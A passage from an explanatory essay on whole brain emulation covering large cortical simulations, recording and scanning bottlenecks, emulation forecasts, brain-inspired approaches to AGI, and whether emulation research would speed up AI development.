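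Several teams have already simulated very large networks. In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (GeekWire, 2025). Each neuron had hundreds of compartments. The model ran on the supercomputer Fugaku and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

The team took its data from two Allen Institute databases, one of cell types and one of connections. The connection database traces bundles of axons between brain regions, not single synapses, so the model's individual synapses can't be copies of those in a real mouse. The model also had no plasticity or neuromodulators, and little detail in its sensory input. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a model of a monkey brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, but that running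 a model does not make it "complete or accurate".

A German-led project aims to simulate a network on the scale of the human cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that the team had demonstrated a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer. But in the underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated at most 230 million neurons, on a different supercomputer, and extrapolated to JUPITER. For larger networks, they had four GPUs each build their share of the network without simulating any activity, and measured the memory and time this took.

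Golosio and colleagues' test network had very little biological detail. It had one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and each neuron received 11,250 inputs from randomly chosen neurons. They also ran a more realistic model of 32 vision-related areas in the macaque cortex, but it had only 4 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time.

A 2024 simulation from Fudan University included as many neurons as a human brain. It ran on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of real speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Golosio and colleagues note that this type of simulation does not store information about individual synapses, which would make it hard to add learning.

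| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 2,600 to 2,900 | Databases of cell types and regional connections |
| Largest actual run by Golosio and colleagues | 230 million | 11,250 | Random |
| Extrapolation to JUPITER | 20 billion | 5,000 | Random |
| Fudan University's human brain | 86 billion | 600 | Extrapolated from an MRI scan |

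These projects show that a computer can run a network the size of a human brain without anyone knowing how a human brain is wired. Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, as saying that even with simulations as large as a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

Computing could still hold back emulation if an accurate model needs as much detail as the one on Fugaku. According to GeekWire, the human cortex has 21 billion neurons, about 2,100 times as many as the mouse cortex. If the work grows in proportion, Fugaku would run a human cortex 32 × 2,100, or about 67,000, times slower than real time, even with enough memory. At that speed, simulating one minute would take about 47 days.

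Fitting a model also takes more computing than running it once, because the modeler has to try many parameter values. Simulating ten minutes of activity in the mouse model a thousand times would occupy all of Fugaku for 222 days. The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail each neuron requires, and finding that out is part of identification.

### Scanning or interpretation?

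Scanning and computing are nearly solved for the fly. Its wiring maps are complete and its models run on ordinary hardware. But the models still lack parameters that more wiring maps would not supply, so wiring is not what holds back emulation of the fly.

If researchers had a reliable formula for calculating a neuron's parameters from its shape, connections and molecules, scanning would become the step that limits progress. They could probably emulate a fly soon after finding the formula, once they had molecular data to go with the wiring. Emulating a mouse would require a much larger scan. Emulating a human brain would take longer still, since Asimov Press estimates, by simple extrapolation from the mouse, that the first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion.

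It is therefore unclear whether scanning a human brain or finding the formula would take longer, and the difference could be large either way. Every new brain needs its own scan, but researchers might need to find the formula only once. Nobody knows how many experiments that would take, especially for the rules of learning.

### Does collecting the data count?

Koene warned in 2012 that good measuring tools are "not the whole solution" because researchers also need a way to turn the data into validated parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues call experimental data the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Part of the difference between these positions comes from what each side counts as identification.

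In the narrow sense, identification means calculating parameters from data already collected. In the broad sense, it also includes the experiments needed for it: choosing inputs, recording responses and testing predictions. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, uses something like the broad sense and counts neuroscience experiments as part of interpreting a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording, mapping and modeling as three separate capabilities.

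Carboncopies, Koene's foundation, is not entirely consistent on this point. Its *Inverse Problem* describes system identification mostly as "functionalizing" a model whose wiring is already known, which means finding the missing parameters the model needs to run. On another page, the foundation adds that identifying each circuit depends on "a tremendous amount of recorded activity data".

Asimov Press says the central challenge is acquiring the data to set neuron parameters correctly. That is an identification problem if "identification" is defined broadly and a measurement problem if it is defined narrowly, but people using either definition would recommend many of the same experiments.

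Two disagreements remain after the terms are settled. One is whether existing methods would work if modelers had all the data they wanted. Two results give some reason to think they would. A good model of the worm followed soon after the first atlas of its responses to stimulation, and Allier and colleagues recovered a simulated fly's parameters almost perfectly.

On the other hand, Lueckmann and colleagues' search found the wrong mechanism in the simulated fish despite perfect recordings. The recordings were passive, and responses to stimulation might have ruled that mechanism out. But working out which additional measurements would distinguish the remaining models is a problem of identification rather than microscopy. On balance, missing data seem to be the larger obstacle in small animals today. Koene's warning still applies, because nobody has tested the fitting methods on a complete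 set of data from a real animal.

The other disagreement concerns mammals, in which no known method can record every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the ability to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The best optical recordings now collect about 20 million measurements a second, from a million neurons sampled 20 times each. Asimov Press sets a target of 200 measurements per neuron per second, which comes to 14 billion for a mouse and about 17 trillion for a human. At fivefold growth, the wait in decades is

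ln(target / current rate) / ln 5

This gives about 41 years for the mouse and 85 for the human, assuming physical limits on recording deep tissue don't stop the trend first.

Anyone who expects a human emulation sooner must therefore expect it to be built without most of the recordings. The proposed substitute is to infer activity from structure and molecules, an approach Asimov Press calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If it works, scanning could become the step that holds emulation back. Otherwise, emulating a mammal may have to wait for a new way to record from living brains.

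Other researchers would accept a less exact model. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. The review proposes combining detailed maps of small samples, statistics about cell types and connections, and MRI scans of the individual, and argues that a model can be only as faithful as the measurements behind it. A model built this way could be useful in medicine, but its individual synapses would mostly be guesses. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and on doubts about its feasibility.

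### Forecasts

Sandberg estimated the arrival of human brain emulation by generating 100,000 random scenarios. In each scenario, emulation arrived when the last of three requirements was in place:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The model randomly sampled a level of biological detail, usually close to detailed electrophysiology, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then extrapolated trends in computing power to find when that budget could buy hardware for a real-time emulation. In the model, large-scale work on scanning and neuroscience began at a random date within 30 years. Scanning then took about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten years, and the time needed for neuroscience had a standard deviation of thirty years.

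Half of the successful scenarios had produced an emulation by 2064. Which requirement came last depended heavily on which historical record of computer performance Sandberg used:

| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| Hardware never sufficient | 20% | 51% |

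In both versions, neuroscience held up the project much more often than scanning did. This follows largely from the wider range of dates that Sandberg assumed for neuroscience, so it gives little support to the view that identification is the bottleneck. Sandberg describes the inputs as personal guesses and says the predictions deserve "a great deal of salt". The model is more useful for showing why it matters which step comes last. If hardware comes last, successful animal emulations will give years of warning, whereas if neuroscience does, a human emulation could arrive suddenly, with enough computing power already available to run many copies.

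*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) uses scenarios instead of probabilities. It lists four necessary technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment. It treats two questions as the most uncertain, namely whether tiny probes could collect enough data inside a living brain and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. These questions produce four scenarios, and the paper rates as most likely the one in which emulation exists by 2063 and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. Progress on the probes has been slow since then, and only dozens of wireless chips have worked in an animal at once. This counts against the forecast unless another source of data can replace the probes.

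The most recent forecast is a 2026 Asimov Press article by Max Schons, who led the work on Zanichelli and colleagues' report. Schons expected an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The estimates draw on conversations with more than 50 researchers and on technological trends.

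| Forecast | Method | Human brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Random scenarios based on Sandberg's own assumptions | 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064, 75% by 2080, if it arrives |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | Four scenarios from two uncertain factors | Likeliest scenario has it by 2063 |
| Schons, 2026 | Expert conversations and trends | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

Schons's budget is hard to reconcile with the same essay's estimate of $100 billion for the first human wiring map. Either mapping would have to become much cheaper, or the project would use up much of the tenfold margin Schons allows for costs. The dates are for a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of a particular person with their memories.

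The forecasts roughly agree on the middle or second half of this century, but their agreement is weak evidence because they all depend heavily on the judgment of people interested in emulation. Earlier projects also suggest caution. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with about €1 billion over a decade. An article that accompanies the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 says that several of Blue Brain's original goals were harder to reach than expected. Schons's forecast for small animals will be the easiest to check. If a well-funded project has not emulated a fly or a young fish by 2034, the later dates should be pushed back too.

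### What AI could and could not speed up

AI already speeds up the digital work. Google's PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading of wiring maps about 80-fold, and language models have begun to write and test candidate circuit models. But speeding up one step saves only the time that the step used to take. Suppose that a ten-year mapping project consists of four years of laboratory work followed by six years of proofreading. If proofreading becomes 80 times faster, the project takes

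4 + 6/80 ≈ 4.1 years

Even instant proofreading would reduce the total only to four years.

More equipment can shorten some of the laboratory work. The Wellcome Trust's plan for the mouse brain called for 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. In principle, 1,200 microscopes could take the same images in a month. AI could help design cheaper microscopes and control the robots that prepare the tissue. The remaining limits would be money, factories and the time it takes to chemically fix and stain a brain.

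Experiments on learning are harder to speed up. If a plasticity rule predicts how a mouse's synapses will change over six weeks of training, the experimenter has to wait six weeks to find out whether it is right. Using a thousand mice would make the answer more precise but would not shorten the wait. If researchers need ten rounds of testing and each depends on the last, the experiments alone take 60 weeks. A better AI could not make the mice learn faster, but it could reduce the number of rounds by choosing more informative experiments.

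AI also cannot extract information that the data don't contain. For example, it cannot tell whether two neurons are connected by a synapse or only share a hidden input if both circuits would produce the same recordings. It could work out which stimulation would distinguish the circuits, but a person or a robot would still have to apply it to living tissue. Slicing destroys the brain, so a team that later discovers it should have recorded something else has to start again with another animal. A careful team would therefore validate the whole procedure on mice before slicing a human brain.

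Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as some individual steps. Asimov Press cites dozens of interdependent steps, practical skills that take years to learn, and delays set by chemistry and physics. The argument is convincing for delays that biology imposes, but less so for shortages of skilled labor, which capable AI and robots could relieve. AI will probably shorten the calculations in system identification more than the experiments, so work on living tissue would account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

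## Does brain-inspired AGI depend on identifying circuits?

An emulation can't be built without identifying the brain's circuits, but AGI might not need them. Koene made the case for copying the brain in four steps:

- Elegant general methods for AGI can be too slow and expensive to run.
- A practical system therefore needs shortcuts suited to its environment.
- The human brain contains many such shortcuts.
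- Researchers can extract them by modeling neurons and circuits.

Koene's 2012 paper allows that one could copy the mind at several levels of abstraction, and gives two reasons for choosing circuits: neuroscientists had a century of experience at that level, and Koene wanted to start from a working human mind and make it more adaptable. The claim that AGI depends on identifying circuits is stronger than Koene's, because it requires that nobody can find a good enough shortcut that takes less work.

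### Are general methods too expensive to run?

Koene cites the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of universal intelligence. Its ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more, and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, since there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of up to ℓ bits and runs each for at most t steps. The time it needs for one decision is roughly

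t·2^ℓ

If ℓ is 100, about the length of a dozen typed characters, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs to try. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them a second would need 40,000 years to make each decision, so Koene was right about methods like this one.

AI developers avoid the exhaustive search by training a neural network with gradient descent, which calculates how each weight affects the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. This may miss the best solution, but the work per step grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of doubling with every added bit. The method is also general: the same procedure works for text, images and games. By December 2026, AI systems trained this way had proved major open theorems and were doing much of the work of writing software, and nobody had copied them from neural circuits. Some general methods still need too much computation to be practical,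 but it is no longer plausible that all of them do.

### Where can the shortcuts come from?

The need for shortcuts has a mathematical basis. Suppose a learner has to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question it has never seen. If every possible world is equally likely, the answer is yes in half of the worlds that fit the learner's data and no in the other half, so no method does better than a coin toss. David Wolpert formalized this in his "no free lunch" theorems. A learner therefore succeeds only if its assumptions suit the world it is in.

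A good assumption can greatly reduce the number of weights a network has to learn. If each of 10,000 units connects to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image, the layer has 100 million weights. A convolutional layer that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the whole image has nine. Using the same filter everywhere assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in any other.

This shortcut came partly from the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the scene, and Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on that idea in 1980. Fukushima relied on published findings from recordings of single cells, without a wiring map or a fitted circuit. The filter also departs from biology, since separate neurons can't share synapses.

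The brain surely contains other useful shortcuts, but they suit an animal that must feed and protect its body. They are also mixed with features that only reflect the limits of living cells, such as slow signals. An engineer who copied a circuit exactly would copy both, and would need further experiments to tell them apart.

Language models get many of their shortcuts from text. Because people wrote that text, the models pick up some of the results of human shortcuts from behavior alone. In system identification terms, a language model is a black-box model of what people write. It can't recover anyone's inner states, as the diary example showed, but AGI doesn't require them. The success of current AI is therefore compatible with Koene's view that the brain is full of useful shortcuts. It mainly weakens the case for identifying circuits to extract those shortcuts.

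### Copying how the brain learns

The main alternative within brain-inspired AI is to copy the brain's learning algorithms and overall architecture and ignore the strengths of particular synapses. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defended this view in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). He compares the brain to machine learning, where a developer writes code that trains a network's billions of weights, and the code is far shorter and easier to understand than the trained network. An adult's synapses correspond to the trained weights, so a developer who knew the brain's learning algorithm could let a machine learn its own weights.

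Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up about 96 percent of the human brain's volume. Byrnes thinks it starts life with nothing useful in it and learns from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely built by the genes and supplies drives such as hunger, pain and the social instincts. On this view, AGI would need a general learning algorithm and a source of rewards. The 96 percent figure depends on Byrnes's hypothesis about which regions learn from scratch, and many neuroscientists think the cortex has more built-in structure than Byrnes proposes.

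Anthony Zador emphasizes built-in structure in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), pointing out that a colt can walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. The genes must therefore provide much of the wiring, but the genome is too small to specify each connection individually.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Picking out one target among 86 billion neurons takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. Even with the lower estimate of 260 trillion synapses, a full list of targets would take

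260 trillion × 36 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 1.5 million times the capacity of the genome, so the genes must contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. The worm's genome, by contrast, is large enough to list every synapse. Listing all 6,200 would take about 51,000 bits, and the genome's 100 million letters hold 200 million bits.

Byrnes would copy the brain's learning algorithm, while Zador would copy the innate wiring that lets animals learn quickly. If either is right, building AGI doesn't require measuring the trillions of synaptic strengths in an adult brain, although emulating a particular person would.

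### Can anyone find the algorithm without the circuit?

A short set of rules may still be hard to find. The genome's size limits how long the innate rules can be, but the number of possible rule sets grows exponentially with their length, so trying them all would be impractical for the same reason Hutter's agent is. The genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry turns the rules into a brain, and nobody can yet infer the cortex's learning algorithm from a DNA sequence.

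The natural reply to Byrnes and Zador is that researchers need circuit data to discover the algorithm. The simulations by Mehta and colleagues and by Asis support this, because someone who watched only the simulated animals' behavior could easily have inferred the wrong algorithm.

However, an AI developer can use a wrong algorithm if it works. Reinforcement learning provides an example. Richard Sutton published the method of temporal-difference learning in 1988. It updates a prediction by comparing it with a slightly later prediction:

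V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the reward expected from situation s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, α is the learning rate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Sutton drew on theories of animal learning, not on circuits. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the term in brackets. The algorithm was already useful by then, and its usefulness didn't depend on what dopamine neurons do.

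A recent model suggests how much can be built from general knowledge of circuits. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a model that researchers at Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook assembled from standard circuits of a few neurons each. In one circuit, excitatory cells compete by driving inhibitory cells that shut down other excitatory cells. The team also included larger brain regions and the effect of neuromodulators such as acetylcholine. Without being trained on animal data, the model learned to sort dot patterns into two categories with nearly the same erratic progress as laboratory animals. A group of its neurons also showed unexpected activity, which the researchers then found in their existing animal recordings.

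This result is evidence that architecture and learning rules matter more than fitted parameters. But the team adjusted the design until it met constraints known from real brains, such as how rhythms synchronize neurons, so the result depended on decades of circuit research. Sorting dots is also an easy task, so success at it is little evidence of whether the same design would lead to general intelligence.

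Brain-inspired AI probably needs some circuit data, but not data from a whole brain. If most of the cortex uses a few learning rules, researchers could look for them by repeatedly measuring the same synapses in small pieces of tissue. A complete wiring map would be of limited help because it shows the circuit at only one moment.

### Copying function without the circuit

Another approach is to train a large artificial network to reproduce recorded brain activity, without identifying the circuit or the learning algorithm. *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models in which predicting brain dynamics accurately takes priority over matching anatomy. The larger ones are often called foundation models, an AI term for networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

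In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as the animals watched videos. They trained the shared core of their network on more than 900 minutes of data from eight of the mice. Other parts of the network estimate where the mouse is looking, adjust for its running and pupil size, and convert the core's output into predicted activity for each neuron. For a new mouse, the team kept the core fixed and fitted only these other parts.

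The model's score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to score above 0.65 on the median neuron, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means that the model explains about 42 percent of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

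The model also predicted responses to moving dots, noise and drifting stripes, although the team had trained it only on natural videos. For drifting stripes, it scored above 0.55 with 16 minutes of video data, while models of single mice again needed more than an hour of data to match it. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset. In related studies, the model's description of each neuron helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and which other neurons it connects to, so training on function alone can give some clues about structure.

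The core is built from convolutions and a standard memory network, and its units don't correspond to particular mouse cells. An experimenter therefore can't silence one type of inhibitory neuron in the core and expect the same effect as in the animal. The model also describes how the cortex responds to video at one stage of the animal's life. It does not learn, set goals or control a body.

### A digital brain from scans

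The Stanford Digital Brain Project aims to do something similar for people. The Transmitter reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned experimental campaigns. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced.

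The project needs two kinds of scanner. An MRI machine with an unusually strong magnet measures blood oxygen and flow at a resolution of about a millimeter, but it responds slowly. A wearable helmet measures the magnetic fields of active neurons with millisecond precision, but it can't locate the neurons well. The scanners will record one after the other, so the model has to combine measurements from different moments. In November 2026, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

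The most ambitious part is the institute's "super-resolution hypothesis", which is that a model constrained to match both kinds of scan, along with detailed behavior, will describe brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, at a level comparable to recordings from implanted electrodes.

There is some reason to hope so. Having to perform a task limits the internal activity a network can use, and training on a task helped Lappalainen and colleagues predict the activity of single neurons in the fly. But their model also needed the fly's cell-to-cell wiring, which neither scanner can measure. In the Stanford model, the extra detail would have to come from the task and the design of the network, and a different design might produce different detail. The project could test this by predicting the activity of single neurons in patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical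 reasons.

Chan also reports that the team wants to predict perturbations, such as where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased to a healthy state. This is hard for a model trained on passive scans, for the reasons discussed with the chain and the fork.

### What the critics say

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) estimates that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain. It describes a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box".

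The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the related concern that a network with millions of parameters may predict well but have no compact description like Newton's laws, which can explain to a child why people spin faster on a chair when they pull in their arms. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that AI models were not built to explain the brain but proposes to perturb and modify them as biologists do with laboratory animals. Such experiments are much easier to do on a model than on a brain, although the findings still have to be checked in a brain.

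These objections matter a great deal for neuroscience and less for AGI. A developer who wants a capable machine can accept one that nobody understands, as users of language models already do. The bigger problem for AGI is that predicting brain activity doesn't by itself produce new abilities. A developer could use a perfect model of a mouse's visual cortex to predict how the cortex responds to a video, but not to learn how to build a machine that plans or reasons.

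Brain data may be more useful as an extra training signal. In *Learning from brains how to regularize machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify images while penalizing them for representing the images differently from the visual cortex of mice. The networks did as well as ordinary ones on clean images and much better on noisy ones. The team used recorded responses and a predictive model, but no wiring map. Andreas Tolias, a senior author of both mouse studies, describes a broader aim in *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain*: designing AI that is smarter, more efficient and easier to interpret. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) also lists better AI systems among the purposes of the company's model of human brain responses.

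### What could AI still gain from the brain?

The remaining case for brain-inspired AI is more about how efficiently and reliably machines do things than whether they can do them. Energy use is the usual example. Flourish, a startup that develops brain-inspired AI, says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy to process information as the human brain, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the card would draw about 600 watts.

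The comparison is of power, not of the energy needed for the same job. A card that draws 30 times as much power as the brain still uses less energy if it finishes a job more than 30 times as fast as a person. Copying the brain's circuits would not save energy on existing hardware. Asimov Press estimates that a simple human emulation would need 20,000 graphics processors. At 600 watts each, they would draw 12 megawatts, or 600,000 times as much as the brain. The brain saves energy because of its physical construction and because most of its neurons are not firing at any moment. Engineers can imitate both without knowing which neuron connects to which.

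The brain has a clearer advantage in learning from little data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much text. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the child also sees and touches things and has innate structure from evolution, while the model learns many more facts and languages. Trained models can also pick up a new task from a few examples. Still, nobody knows how to train a language model to adult ability on as few words as a child hears, and a learning algorithm taken from the brain might help.

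Robustness is a less certain advantage. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make an artificial network misclassify it, but people are fooled by illusions too, and larger models have become more reliable without any input from neuroscience. The mouse experiment shows that brain data can improve robustness, but not that it is the most efficient way to do so.

If AI developers need something from the brain, it is therefore most likely to be a learning rule, a kind of innate structure or a more efficient chip design. Each of these might come from identifying particular circuits, and it isn't obvious that any would require identifying a whole brain.

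### Would partial success lead to AGI first?

Some people have hoped that an emulated person would be a safer form of advanced AI, because it would start out with human values. The author of the Asimov Press article began with a similar hope, that brain emulation could bring AI closer to human values, but has become less certain of it because AI is developing so quickly. Critics of emulation research go further and argue that it would make the danger worse. Their argument has four steps:

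1. An emulation needs many separate advances, such as accurate models of neurons, rules for learning, and knowledge of how the brain's regions work together.
2. Some of these are much harder than others, so researchers will have a partial emulation long before a complete one.
3. AI developers can use the parts without copying a human faithfully, because they can fill the gaps with ordinary machine learning.
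4. They have more money and stronger incentives than emulation researchers, so they will use the parts first.

Suppose an emulation needs five advances, each arriving at a random time in the next 50 years. On average, the first arrives after about 8 years and the last after about 42. AI developers would have more than three decades to use the earlier advances before an emulation was possible. Investors are already funding this kind of work. SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

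The argument is convincing about the order of events, but less convincing about their importance. Most of the parts may have little value to AI developers. Neither a wiring map nor a model with fixed synapses contains a learning rule. If only the learning rule matters, it arrives in the example after an average of 25 years, not 8, and has a one in five chance of arriving last. It would also have to improve on whatever methods developers were using by then. AI has borrowed little from neuroscience in recent years, and critics say this is because neuroscience hasn't yet found the powerful parts. They may be right, but then the past record doesn't support the prediction.

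On the other side is a rough estimate that money spent on emulation hardly affects when AGI arrives. Suppose that neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress. A year of neuroscience then moves AI forward by

0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days

If the relevant basic research costs $1.5 billion a year, a $100 million emulation project adds a fifteenth of a year's work and brings AGI forward by less than a day. By the same calculation, Flourish's $500 million would bring it forward by less than four days.

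The 3 percent is a guess based on where the main ideas in AI came from. The artificial neuron and the convolutional network owe a lot to neuroscience, while backpropagation (the standard way to compute training gradients), the transformer and diffusion models owe it little or nothing. But this count weights every idea equally, even though none of the later ones would exist without the artificial neuron. The estimate also assumes that every dollar spent on neuroscience is equally useful to AI. If a company that looks specifically for learning algorithms is ten times as effective per dollar as the average laboratory, Flourish's money is worth about five weeks.

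A small average effect can also come from a small chance of a large jump. Suppose neuroscience has a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AGI forward by five years. A $100 million project is 1/150 of a decade's spending, so its share of that chance is about 0.13 percent. The average effect is still only 2.4 days, but the project would most likely have no effect at all.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the estimate concerns what a modest budget is likely to achieve, while the critics describe what would happen if emulation research mostly succeeded. They disagree mainly about how much a learning algorithm from the brain would still add to AI by the time someone finds it. If AI keeps improving at its current pace, the algorithm may add very little, since even optimistic forecasts put human emulation in the late 2040s. But it could be worth far more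 than one would expect from the 3 percent figure if progress stalls because machines need too much data.

This also affects which research is risky. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes supports mapping the brain's wiring, partly because it could show how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human social instincts, which might help people design safer motives for brain-like AGI. Someone who accepts the critics' argument could agree with Byrnes about wiring maps and still object to experiments that track how synapses in the cortex change during learning. An emulation that can learn depends most on those experiments, which are also the most likely to be useful to AI developers.
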